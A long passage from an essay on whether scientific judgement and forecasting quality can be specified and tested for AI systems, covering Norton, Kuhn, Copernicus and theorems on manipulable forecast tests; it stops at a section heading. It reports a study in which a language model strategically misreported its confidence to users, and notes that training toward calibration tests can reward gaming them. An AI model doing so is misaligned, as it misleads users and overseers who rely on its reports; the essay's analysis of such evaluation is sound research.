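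To show that a rule is inadequate for some purpose, a critic would have to name a field, an amount of data and a tolerable error rate, and then show that the rule exceeds that rate. None of these theorems does that. The guarantees for universal methods cover all computable worlds, but only in the long run, so they don't ensure that the first 300 patients will be enough. Supporters therefore also have to argue that their assumptions suit the field, as Bengio and colleagues do when they assume that at least one of their causal models is correct. Sterkenburg thinks that studying these assumptions is more useful than trying to get closer to a universal ideal, which in practice offers little guidance beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

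It is therefore uncertain how short the definition is. Bayes' rule and the sum over programs fit on a page, but a usable definition must also specify which hypotheses to favour until there are enough data to correct a bad choice. In a field with plenty of data, an ordinary programming language may be enough. Where experiments are few and expensive, the specification may need to include much of what an experienced researcher in the field knows.

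## The case that scientific judgement cannot be written down as one rule

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that an inference is good because of some fact about its subject, never because of its form. Supporters of a short definition can accept that each field needs its own assumptions, but they still need one rule for what to do with them, and Norton thinks the assumptions alone make an inference good.

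### Bismuth and wax

His main example is a pair of inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The two have exactly the same form, but chemists trust the first after measuring a few samples, and nobody should trust the second. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whereas samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. (Only generally, because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in forms with different melting points.)

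Repairing the rule by restricting it to uniform things requires a definition of "uniform" that works for every subject. The definition can either list facts like the one about elements, which makes the rule no longer general, or count things as uniform when it is safe to generalise about them, which is circular. Norton thinks every proposed rule of induction faces this choice. Bertrand Russell's list of postulates included one that ruled out action at a distance. If all induction depended on it, people could learn nothing from experience in a world where distant objects affect each other directly.

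Appeals to simplicity also depend on facts. Suppose a biologist counts a colony of bacteria every hour and gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling and a polynomial of degree four both fit the counts perfectly, but ten hours after the first count, doubling predicts 1,024 bacteria and the polynomial predicts 386. The biologist chooses doubling because she knows that cells divide. Solomonoff's reasoner would probably choose it too, since "double every hour" is a shorter program than a polynomial with five coefficients. But the biologist also knows that the doubling will stop when the food runs out, which she couldn't learn from these five counts.

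This account explains why scientists become better at drawing conclusions as they learn more. Before Antoine Lavoisier and the rise of modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties all samples of a substance would share. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, a few measurements were enough to establish this. They also learned that they had failed to turn lead into gold because no chemical process could do it, but had failed to make organic matter from inorganic matter only because they hadn't found the right method.

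### Putting the facts into the prior

A Bayesian can reproduce both of Norton's verdicts. Suppose a chemist is 99% sure that all samples of a given element melt at the same temperature, but only 5% sure of this for wax. One measurement doesn't change either figure, because a single sample has a melting point whether or not the others share it. After melting one piece of bismuth at 271°C, she is therefore at least 99% sure that the next piece will melt there too. If different waxes are spread evenly over 40 degrees, her probability that the next piece of wax will match the first to the nearest degree is

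0.05 + 0.95 × (1/40) ≈ 7%

Bayes' rule gives sensible answers here, but the difference between them comes entirely from the 99% and the 5%, which are facts about chemistry.

Norton accepts that Bayesianism is the most general system now in favour, but thinks it is general because it gives little guidance until people supply probabilities. He illustrates this with the hypothesis that all swans are white. If it is true, the next swan will certainly be white, so seeing a white one can't count against it. How much the sighting counts in favour depends on how common white swans would be if the hypothesis were false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis becomes 91% confident if only a tenth of swans would otherwise be white, but stays close to 50% if 99% would be.

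The Bayesian can answer that the numbers come from experience. If chemists have tested fifty elements and found every one uniform, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 51/52, or about 98%, that the next one will be uniform. But to apply the rule, the chemists must already know which substances to group together as elements. Solomonoff's reasoner could find the grouping itself, because programs that use it would predict the measurements better and gain weight.

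This reply keeps the specification compact, since the chemistry arrives as data. But nobody could check whether 98% is the right figure, because no computer can finish the calculation that defines it. Chemists could instead write their background knowledge directly into the prior, where other chemists could read and correct it. But that prior would be about as long as the chemistry it contained, and geologists would need a different one.

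### Five criteria that conflict

Norton's examples concern generalisations within a settled science. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, was interested in how scientists choose between whole theories. In an essay printed in 1977, Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, names five things that scientists want from a theory:

- accuracy, or agreement with observations
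- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
- scope beyond the facts it was designed to explain
- simplicity
- fruitfulness in leading to new discoveries

He agreed with the traditional view that these criteria are vital to science, but he argued that they don't determine the choice, because scientists can interpret each one differently and the criteria often conflict.

Accuracy alone may not settle which of two theories is better, because each may be more accurate about different facts. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. The rival oxygen theory explained how weights change in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. To choose by accuracy, a chemist first had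 to decide which facts mattered more. Kuhn held that chemists could disagree about this without breaking any rule of good science.

*Scientific objectivity*, a set of lecture slides (Berkovski 2014), covers the objection that such differences should disappear as evidence accumulates, much as Bayesians with different priors converge. Kuhn's answer, also in the slides, is that subjective factors would still play a part. Norton objects to Kuhn on different grounds. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of his later work, he argues that calling the criteria "values" wrongly suggests that people are free to choose them. Two people can legitimately hold opposite values, but whether simpler theories tend to be true in some field depends on the world. If Norton is right, a specification could in principle weight each criterion correctly, but the weights would differ between fields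 and scientists would have to discover them.

### What a score would have said about Copernicus

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun. The established system, devised by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, put a stationary Earth at the centre. Astronomers could measure how accurate each system's predictions were.

Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, compared his own measurements with one set of Ptolemaic tables and one set of Copernican tables. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* reports that the Ptolemaic tables did better for Venus and Saturn, and the Copernican ones for Mars and Jupiter. Even for Mars, the Copernican tables were off by nearly 5 degrees in 1593, about ten times the width of the full Moon, according to Physics Today (2011).

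Both traditions typically misplaced Mars by about 2 degrees. If a forecaster from each had announced a bell curve of that width around the position in their tables, their logarithmic scores would have been about equal, and a Bayesian would have stayed close to her prior. Johannes Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses and reduced the errors to minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). If his typical error was 2 minutes, a sixtieth of the earlier one, each observation would typically have multiplied the odds in his favour by about sixty. Someone who had given his theory one chance in a thousand would have been over 99% sure of it after three observations.

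A preference for simplicity wouldn't clearly have settled the choice between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's before Kepler. Kuhn notes that calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, including why they sometimes appear to move backwards, but he added small circles to get the details right.

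Program length gives no obvious answer either. Each of Ptolemy's five planets has one circle whose motion matches the Sun's yearly motion. If storing the length of the year takes 20 bits, a program that stores it once instead of five times saves 80 bits, which would favour Copernicus by a factor of 2^80. But if each extra small circle needs 60 bits for its size, speed and starting position, two more of them in Copernicus's system would reverse the advantage. These bit counts are invented, and the real ones would depend on the programming language and on how precisely the tables had to fit. A program for Brahe's own system, in which the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits the Earth, could also store the year once.

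Some evidence pointed clearly the wrong way. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, an effect called parallax. Ancient astronomers saw no shift and took this as a reason to reject the Sun-centred system of Aristarchus. Suppose one of them gave the two systems equal odds, but thought there was only a 5% chance that the stars were far enough away to hide the shift. Bayes' rule would have lowered his probability for the Sun-centred system, now known to be the better one, from 50% to about 5%. He would have reasoned correctly from a badly wrong estimate of the distance to the stars. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured a star's parallax in 1838.

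A defender of the predictive score can say that it gave the right answer in 1543, because the available evidence didn't settle the matter. That seems a fair defence of it as a standard for belief, but astronomers also had to decide which theory to work on. Kuhn points out that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to choose the Sun-centred system, the improvements that made it accurate would never have come. A Bayesian could try to calculate the value of working on each theory, but most of the value of Copernicus's system lay in theories that nobody had yet thought of.

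### Training AI scientists on verifiable rewards

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this history to AI in his 2026 essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, after interviewing the physicist Michael Nielsen about how people recognise scientific progress. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers reward a model whenever an automatic check confirms its answer. The method works very well for mathematics and programming, where checks take seconds, and some people expect it to work equally well for science. Patel argues that it can't easily train a model to make major conceptual breakthroughs. He overstates one part of his case by calling Copernicus's model less accurate than Ptolemy's, since Brahe found mixed results when he compared them, but equal accuracy is enough for his argument.

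He also shows how the same strategy can succeed once and then fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. They never found it, because the fault was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. The two inferences had the same form, as did those about bismuth and wax. A reward based on the first case would have encouraged a model to look for Vulcan.

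Sometimes better data make a partly correct theory look worse. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers, but measurements put chlorine's at 35.5. His supporters suggested that the samples were impure, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity. They then suggested that the weights might be simple fractions, but as measurements improved, chlorine's figure moved to 35.46, which looked less like a simple fraction. Almost a century later, scientists realised that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, atoms of different weights that are chemically indistinguishable. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight near 35 and the rest near 37, which explains the average.

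Patel concludes that a community of AI scientists would need members with different biases, some of whom would pursue an unpopular idea for decades. One reader made a similar point, that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, while scientists argue about what the objective should be.

The essay doesn't estimate how common such cases are. Astronomers confirmed Neptune quickly, and many scientific questions take days or months to settle. The need for stubborn individuals also doesn't show that no rule exists. A central rule could assign some researchers to unpopular theories, and each could honestly report a 5% chance of success and keep working. The specification would then apply to the community as a whole, which fits Kuhn's view that the judgement of a trained group is the best criterion available. But someone would still have to decide which unpopular theories to pursue, since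 there are far more bad ones than any community could support.

### A perfect predictor

Defenders of Solomonoff's definition can challenge critics to name a part of good reasoning that never affects a prediction. The physicist David Deutsch gave a different kind of example in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He imagined an oracle, given to us by aliens, that could predict the outcome of any experiment but never explained anything. If engineers described a spaceship to it, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and design a better one. Deutsch concluded that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. In a sense the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

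To find the best ship design by giving the oracle every possible one, engineers would have to know what "best" meant before starting. They would also have to test about 10^301 versions of a ship with only 1,000 yes-or-no design choices. Explanations let people skip almost all of those versions. Deutsch's argument therefore shows that a predictor's score measures its answers but not the ability to find questions worth asking. It doesn't show that an explanation contains something that couldn't be learned from a perfect predictor.

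Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe an AI system that produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors, all theoretically more sensitive than existing ones. Calculations confirmed the designs, but after half a year of study the researchers still couldn't say why they worked. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, make a similar complaint that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts a protein's final shape without showing how the protein reaches it. They think the main aim of science is human understanding, so even an AI that always gave correct answers wouldn't be doing science. People who mainly want new medicines may care less about understanding.

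The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks have a short definition of understanding, which is that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. De Regt's work helped Krenn's group to build Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as simple graphs, and the researchers could often see at once why its solutions worked. But it is hard to say what "without exact calculation" means for a computer. Krenn and Champion therefore turned the definition into a test of whether a machine can teach what it knows, and they acknowledge that nobody can run this test on a large scale. The definition is short, but checking whether a machine meets it takes too much human time.

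### Setting only a minimum standard

A specification can be useful without settling hard disputes like the one between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. It could exclude only clearly bad reasoning, such as inventing data or ignoring contrary results. Both sides in the phlogiston dispute could have met that standard.

Drawing partly on Kuhn, Thais and colleagues propose five norms for scientific AI: traceability, coherence, verifiability, calibration and intelligibility. Developers could write these into a "scientific constitution", a set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. One principle would be that "conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning". They present no experiments, and they list as open questions how to handle conflicts between principles and how to tell better reasoning from superficial compliance.

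The list is short, but applying it requires knowledge of each field. Verifying a result in particle physics usually means that another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Astronomers can't rerun a supernova, so they look for independent lines of evidence that agree. Thais and colleagues regard these as two forms of one universal norm. Norton could reply that the facts of each field determine what counts as verification, and that the shared word "verification" adds little.

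Some parts of a minimum standard can be stated briefly and checked easily. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, or that an AI's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%. Other parts have no clear boundary. Kuhn thought Joseph Priestley was unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but he also thought no historian could identify the moment when Priestley's resistance became unscientific. A standard loose enough to allow honest stubbornness would also allow a lot of bad science, and a system that meets it may be no more useful than the sorting program that always returns an empty list.

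### Learning the standard instead of writing it

Most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot write down how they do it, and scientists may judge theories in the same way. If so, developers could collect many examples of good judgement and train a model to reproduce it.

Krenn's group has collected some of the necessary data. More than a hundred research group leaders in the Max Planck Society helped rate over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas by how interesting they were. Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. A model trained on the ratings might predict them anyway, but it would learn what these scientists found interesting when they answered, not which ideas later proved fruitful. For example, a model trained on the opinions of astronomers in 1550 would probably have learned to prefer Ptolemy's system to Copernicus's.

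Developers could also reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of its final answer, which would discourage it from reaching correct conclusions by bad arguments. However, Thais and colleagues point out that programs can often check a step in mathematics or code, whereas experts may have to judge whether a scientific inference has the right level of uncertainty or confuses correlation with cause. Those judgements would again take up experts' time, and the experts may disagree.

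To avoid relying on scientists' opinions, Krenn and Champion suggest creating simulated worlds with known laws, letting programs try different rules for forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and keeping the rules that lead to the best discoveries. The feedback could come in minutes instead of centuries, which would partly answer Patel. They warn that the programs might learn to exploit the measure of success instead of doing good science. If Norton is right, the rules that succeed may also depend on facts about the simulations, such as how often the simplest law is the true one, and they would carry over only if our world were similar in those respects.

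If the learned standard is a neural network, it also loses the main advantage of a specification, that people can read it and argue about it. Developers would be using one model that nobody can read to judge another. They could compare its verdicts with those of experts, but mostly in cases the experts have already settled, and they would most want to use it in cases that are still unsettled.

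## What a forecaster's record can and cannot prove

If nobody can write down how a good scientist judges evidence, developers could instead specify only the results. They might require an AI to give the true probability of every event it forecasts, ask it thousands of questions whose answers will later be known, and then compare its forecasts with the outcomes. A single forecast proves little, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather. A long record seems as if it should distinguish forecasters who know the true probabilities from those who don't.

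Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied what a forecaster's record can prove. They have found that a record can't prove the forecaster knows the subject unless the tester already knows something about it, has a rival forecaster for comparison, or can rely on limits to the forecaster's computing power. But a record can support some weaker claims, which may be enough for many purposes.

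### Rain every other day

Calibration is a weak requirement for a forecaster. *Calibration*, a survey of the subject by Foster and Vohra (2011), shows this with three forecasters. Suppose it rains every second day without exception. The first forecaster alternates between 0% and 100% and is always right. The second says 50% every day. It rains on half of those days, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she has missed an obvious pattern. The third has noticed the pattern but is cautious, so he says 10% before dry days and 90% before wet ones. He isn't calibrated, because it never rains on his 10% days.

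The Brier score is more informative. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. It splits exactly into two parts, the calibration error and the variation that remains among days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2023) work out both parts for the forecasters who are calibrated, and the same formula covers the cautious one:

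| Forecasts | Calibration error | Remaining variation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The score puts the three forecasters in a sensible order but, like other proper scores, it can't show whether a single forecaster is good enough. If rain were a coin toss, 0.25 would be the best score anyone could expect. To judge whether 0.25 is good, the tester has to know how predictable the weather is, and she probably hired a forecaster because she doesn't know that. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score.

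Checking calibration separately on odd and even days would expose the forecaster who always says 50%. But if the weather cycled through two dry days and two wet ones, she would pass both checks. To catch her, the tester would also have to check her calibration on days that follow two dry ones.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run even in the contrary climate that Oakes and Dawid described, as long as the weather doesn't depend on that day's random choice. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that she can do this for every sequence of weather, even if she knows no meteorology.

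She can do this by correcting her past mistakes, an approach that *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys. Suppose she announces only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. So far it has rained too often on days when she said 40%, and not often enough on days when she said 50%. Today she chooses between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, choosing 40% makes that tally worse and choosing 50% improves the other. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. If she sets the odds of each choice correctly, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

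She can always find either a tally with no error or a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts. It can't have rained too rarely on days when she said 0%, or too often on days when she said 100%, so if every tally has some error, the tallies must switch from too wet to too dry somewhere in between. She can make the remaining error as small as she likes by using finer steps than 10%.

In 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this result to long lists of checks, including the list of everything a program could check. If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who passes a separate check on the days after dry ones must eventually announce a chance of rain close to 100% on those days, so she will have learned the pattern. But the guarantee covers only her past forecasts. Her forecasts for the distant future may still be wrong, even after enough time has passed that her record shows no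 conflict with the weather.

### Why an impostor can pass

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass a very wide class of tests, not just calibration. Suppose a tester fixes in advance a number of days and a rule for deciding, from the forecasts and the weather, whether the forecaster passes. Suppose also that anyone who gives the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of weather.

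The proof relies on the minimax theorem from game theory, which rock-paper-scissors illustrates. If a player knew how likely her opponent was to choose each move, she could always find a reply that at least broke even on average. The theorem implies that a single random strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, so she doesn't need to know those odds. That strategy is to play each move with probability one third.

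In Sandroni's game, Nature chooses a process that generates the weather, and the forecaster chooses a forecasting method and wins if she passes the test. Whatever process Nature chooses, a forecaster who knew it could announce its true probabilities and win at least 95% of the time, because the tester designed the test to pass true experts at least that often. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of forecasting methods therefore wins at least 95% of the time against every process. A fixed sequence of weather is also a process, with every probability either 0% or 100%, so the mixture works on each sequence too.

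Even if Nature chooses among processes at random, the outcomes still have true probabilities, because a lottery over processes is itself a process. An expert who knew the lottery could announce those probabilities.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example that needs no theorem. A forecaster passes the test if her forecasts gave the actual weather a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Suppose the test lasts 10 days and the benchmark is a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 possible weather sequences the same probability. The impostor picks one sequence at random and announces that it won't happen and that the other 1,023 are equally likely. Each of those gets a probability of 1/1,023 instead of 1/1,024, so she passes unless the weather follows the sequence she picked. Her chance of passing is 99.9%. The tester could require forecasters to beat the benchmark by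 a much wider margin, but then a true expert would fail whenever the benchmark was close to the truth.

The general result depends on several assumptions:

- The test must be likely to pass a true expert under every conceivable process.
- It must reach a verdict after a finite number of days.
- It must use only the weather and the forecasts that the forecaster actually made.
- The forecaster must know the test and be able to choose at random.
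- There must be no limit on her computing power.

Secretly picking a test at random from several that each pass true experts doesn't help, because the random choice amounts to another test of the same kind. Dropping the time limit doesn't help either. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass many tests that a true expert is likely to pass. The result covers tests that may take forever to pass someone, as long as any rejection comes after finitely many days and doesn't depend on what the forecaster would have predicted later. Eran Shmaya then removed the finite-time condition on rejections.

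### Do forecasters really cheat?

Failing a manipulable test is still informative, because most forecasters don't use a minimax strategy to pass it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected ten-year forecasts by political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Current AI models are also overconfident, though less severely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

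Passing is weaker evidence, particularly when the forecaster gains from passing. Foster and Vohra point out that money managers can use financial derivatives to produce steady returns while hiding a small chance of a very large loss. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a month, more than half of these managers will have a spotless record after five years.

Language models can also report confidence strategically. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), experimenters told a language model its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose how much confidence to signal to a user. It misreported at least 50% of the time in 75 of 100 settings, nearly always in the same direction. The problem persisted on real tasks, where the model's signals became less informative.

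These experiments don't show models using a strategy as elaborate as Sandroni's. But developers who train a system to pass a calibration test reward any method that passes, and choosing forecasts to correct old tallies may be easier to learn than meteorology.

### The price of catching an impostor

One way out is to require the forecaster to hand over her whole theory at the start, including what she would predict after weather that never happens. The tester then uses the theory to calculate a deadline, a number of days n such that the theory gives less than a 1% chance that the first n days are dry and it rains later. The tester rejects the theory if this happens. A true expert fails this test less than 1% of the time. An impostor who picks a theory at random can't be safe on every sequence of weather, because every theory has a deadline. If the weather stays dry long enough to have at least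 a 99% chance of passing her theory's deadline, and it then rains, she fails at least 99% of the time.

This is a simplified version of the test in *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), which uses infinitely many reference sequences instead of only "dry for ever". Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of this type exists, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni avoided this assumption and gave an explicit formula.

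Such a test has little practical force. A theory that gives rain a one-in-a-billion chance each day has a deadline of about 4.6 billion days, or more than 12 million years. In the simplified version, a single early shower lets everyone pass. Olszewski and Sandroni guarantee only that no strategy is safe on every sequence in their own test. They don't claim that the test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster, or that a passing theory must be close to the truth. The guarantee would deter an impostor who judges a strategy by its worst case, but a more optimistic one might take the test anyway.

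Using predictions for events that didn't happen may still work better for AI than for people. A tester can run a copy of a program on as many invented histories as her computing power allows, but no human forecaster can write down what she would say after every possible history.

### Assuming something about the subject

A more practical solution is to limit which theories are allowed. Suppose the tester knows that every patient in a trial has the same chance of recovery, independently of the others, but not what that chance is. The forecaster then has to name one probability at the start. She can no longer announce that a particular sequence won't happen, because no single probability of recovery has that effect.

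The tester can then compare her score with that of Laplace's rule, which starts by giving every possible recovery rate equal weight and updates after each patient. Suppose the true chance of recovery is 70%, and 700 of 1,000 patients recover. The expert who said 70% finishes about 3.3 ahead of the rule in logarithmic score, while someone who guessed 60% finishes about 18 behind. To beat the rule, an impostor would have to guess within about four percentage points of the observed rate, and closer still with more patients.

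Pomatto proved when this kind of test is possible. The tester must be able to average the allowed theories into a forecast that, with enough data, she could tell apart from every one of them. Laplace's rule is such an average here, because its probability keeps changing and those of the allowed theories never do. The method also works when tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) covers processes in which the order of the outcomes makes no difference, and its test needs only the forecasts actually made. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) had shown that a mild restriction on the theories can be enough to let a tester discredit false experts with limited data.

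The drawback of limiting the allowed theories is that the tester rejects a true expert whose theory lies outside the set. A test that allowed only circular orbits would have rejected Kepler. This fits Norton's view that inferences depend on facts about their subject, because the tester has to know some of those facts before she can use a record to identify someone who knows more.

### Comparing rivals

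A tester needs to know less when comparing two forecasters than when judging one. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one forecaster says so while the other says 50%. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, the first forecaster gave that record about 3,700 times the probability that the second did. No strategy lets the second forecaster reliably avoid this. If one forecaster gives the true probabilities, the chance that the other will ever have given the record 100 times the probability she did is at most 1%. Foster and Vohra describe a 2008 test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein based on this kind of comparison. It works within a fixed time and assumes nothing about the weather, only that one of the forecasters is informed.

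Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. The comparison can therefore identify the better of two AI systems, but it can't show that the better one forecasts well.

Comparing rival forecasters can also reveal their mistakes. Suppose it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last months of a three-month season and never in the middle month. One forecaster says 1/3 for the first two months and 2/3 for the last. The other says 2/3 for the first month and 1/3 for the last two. Both are perfectly calibrated, but it never rains on the days when both say 1/3. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar example. In 2008 Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts.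 Both forecasters here would fail it, while someone who knew the true probabilities would pass. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass because she doesn't know what her rivals will announce.

### Limits on computing power

By the minimax theorem, a winning strategy exists, but it might take far too long to compute. In a 2009 paper, Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that uses this difficulty. They interpret the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its possible factors, and reject a forecaster who doesn't give a high probability to a correct list when one appears. The tester can check a list quickly by multiplying the factors together. To be able to pass on every sequence, an impostor would have to find the factors herself, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

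This rules out some impostors, but not those who cheat at calibration by keeping tallies, which takes almost no computing power. It also doesn't settle what a pass means if the forecaster has far more computing power than the tester. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which would apply to any advanced AI that people examine with short programs.

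### Indistinguishable from reality

The theorems are a problem for a tester who wants to know whether a forecaster has special knowledge, but they help someone who only wants forecasts with certain properties, because they show that a program can produce such forecasts however the world behaves. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a specification requiring that no test on a stated list can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes generated using the forecasts.

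They use the example of a medical board that is auditing a program's predictions of five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. Some outcomes are real, and others come from tossing a coin weighted by the program's prediction for that patient. A test A looks at a file and either accepts it or doesn't. The program meets the specification if, for every test A on the list,

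|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference that the board will tolerate.

Suppose half the patients smoke, and 40% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers survive. A program that predicts 60% for everyone is calibrated overall. But a test that accepts only smokers who survived accepts 20% of the real cases and 30% of the simulated ones, so the program fails for any ε below ten percentage points. A forecaster who says 50% every day when rainy and dry days alternate fails in the same way. A test for "dry yesterday, rain today" accepts half of the real days but only a quarter of the simulated ones.

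A failure also shows how to repair the program. In this case, the developers should lower the predictions for smokers and raise them for everyone else. Each repair reduces the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least about ε². That distance starts at no more than 1, so the process must end within roughly 1/ε² repairs, or about 400 if ε is five percentage points. The finished program needs to be only about that many times larger than the tests, however complicated the disease is. Developers can therefore prove before they start that some program of moderate size meets the specification, which is unusual among the specifications in the debate about AI scientists.

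### What the auditor may see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can question the program about any patient it likes, and at the fourth, it can read the code. At the second level, the specification is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration both overall and within every group on a list. The 1/ε² figure applies to the first two levels.

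Once the board can ask its own questions, the program may have to be far larger to pass, because questions make even a weak auditor much more powerful. Suppose the board can check the program's answers to easy problems directly, and can reduce each harder problem to several easier ones. It can then use the answers it has checked to check answers to slightly harder problems, and continue up to problems it could never solve alone. Assuming that certain well-studied problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe, Dwork and colleagues prove that for some subjects, no program of moderate size can pass every quick test of this type. They conclude that auditors of risk predictions should at least be able to question the program, not just see its past predictions.

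A program can meet the specification and still make wrong predictions. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation on their files can separate the two groups. A program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone meets the specification, although no patient's true probability of survival is 50%. Dwork and colleagues accept that developers can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal.

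This is the best answer available to a doctor with only those files. It stops being the best when somebody invents a blood test that separates the two groups. The old program then fails a new check, and developers have to repair it again. The specification can accommodate discoveries made elsewhere, but it never requires the program to think of the blood test.

### The same idea for language models

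Developers train a language model to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by lowering its logarithmic loss, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that this training can make whole passages from the model indistinguishable from the training text to any checking program below a certain size.

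If such a checker could tell the model's passages from real ones, we could lower the model's loss by making it less likely to write the passages the checker flags. A slightly larger network could contain both the model and the checker. So if training a slightly larger network hardly lowers the loss, no such checker exists, and we can conclude this without searching for one. For passages of 100 tokens and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the loss must fall by less than 0.000025 per token.

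The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size. The model may also have to run for an astronomically long time. For example, a person can write a large number followed by its prime factors by choosing the factors first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number.

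For an AI scientist, the more serious limit is that the model matches its training text, not the world. If a third of the papers in that text contain a statistical error that a small program can detect, about a third of the model's papers must contain it too, because otherwise the program could distinguish them from the training papers. The theorem would guarantee correct reasoning only if the training text were correct, as it might be if it consisted of computer-checked proofs.

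*Defensive Generation* (2026) compares a model's output with outcomes as they arrive, and gives language generation as one of its examples. Earlier methods either handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one, which is impossible when the list is huge. The new method avoids both restrictions and runs efficiently. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictions of when a language model is reliable. This use seems promising because people can often check whether an answer was right, and a developer can name the groups that matter, such as questions about drug doses.

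### Specifications that a record can test

A developer who wants to use a record should therefore avoid the specification "gives the true probabilities", except in fields where people already know the form of the true theory. Similarly, good forecasts can't show that a network has reached the target of the Scientist AI's Predictor, which is the posterior of an ideal reasoner.

Developers can use a proper score to test whether a system forecasts better than a particular rival on a given set of questions. They can also test whether it is calibrated within each specified group, and whether any program on a stated list can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. A laboratory could require an AI that predicts which compounds are toxic to pass all three tests. An impostor could pass the calibration test with forecasts that carry little information, but would then score worse than a rival who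 knew some chemistry.

These specifications need enough settled cases to measure the differences, and new cases have to resemble the old ones. People also have to name the rivals, the groups and the tests. In 1815, no chemist could have required an AI's predictions to be calibrated separately for chlorine's two isotopes, because nobody knew isotopes existed.

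## What spot-checking can guarantee

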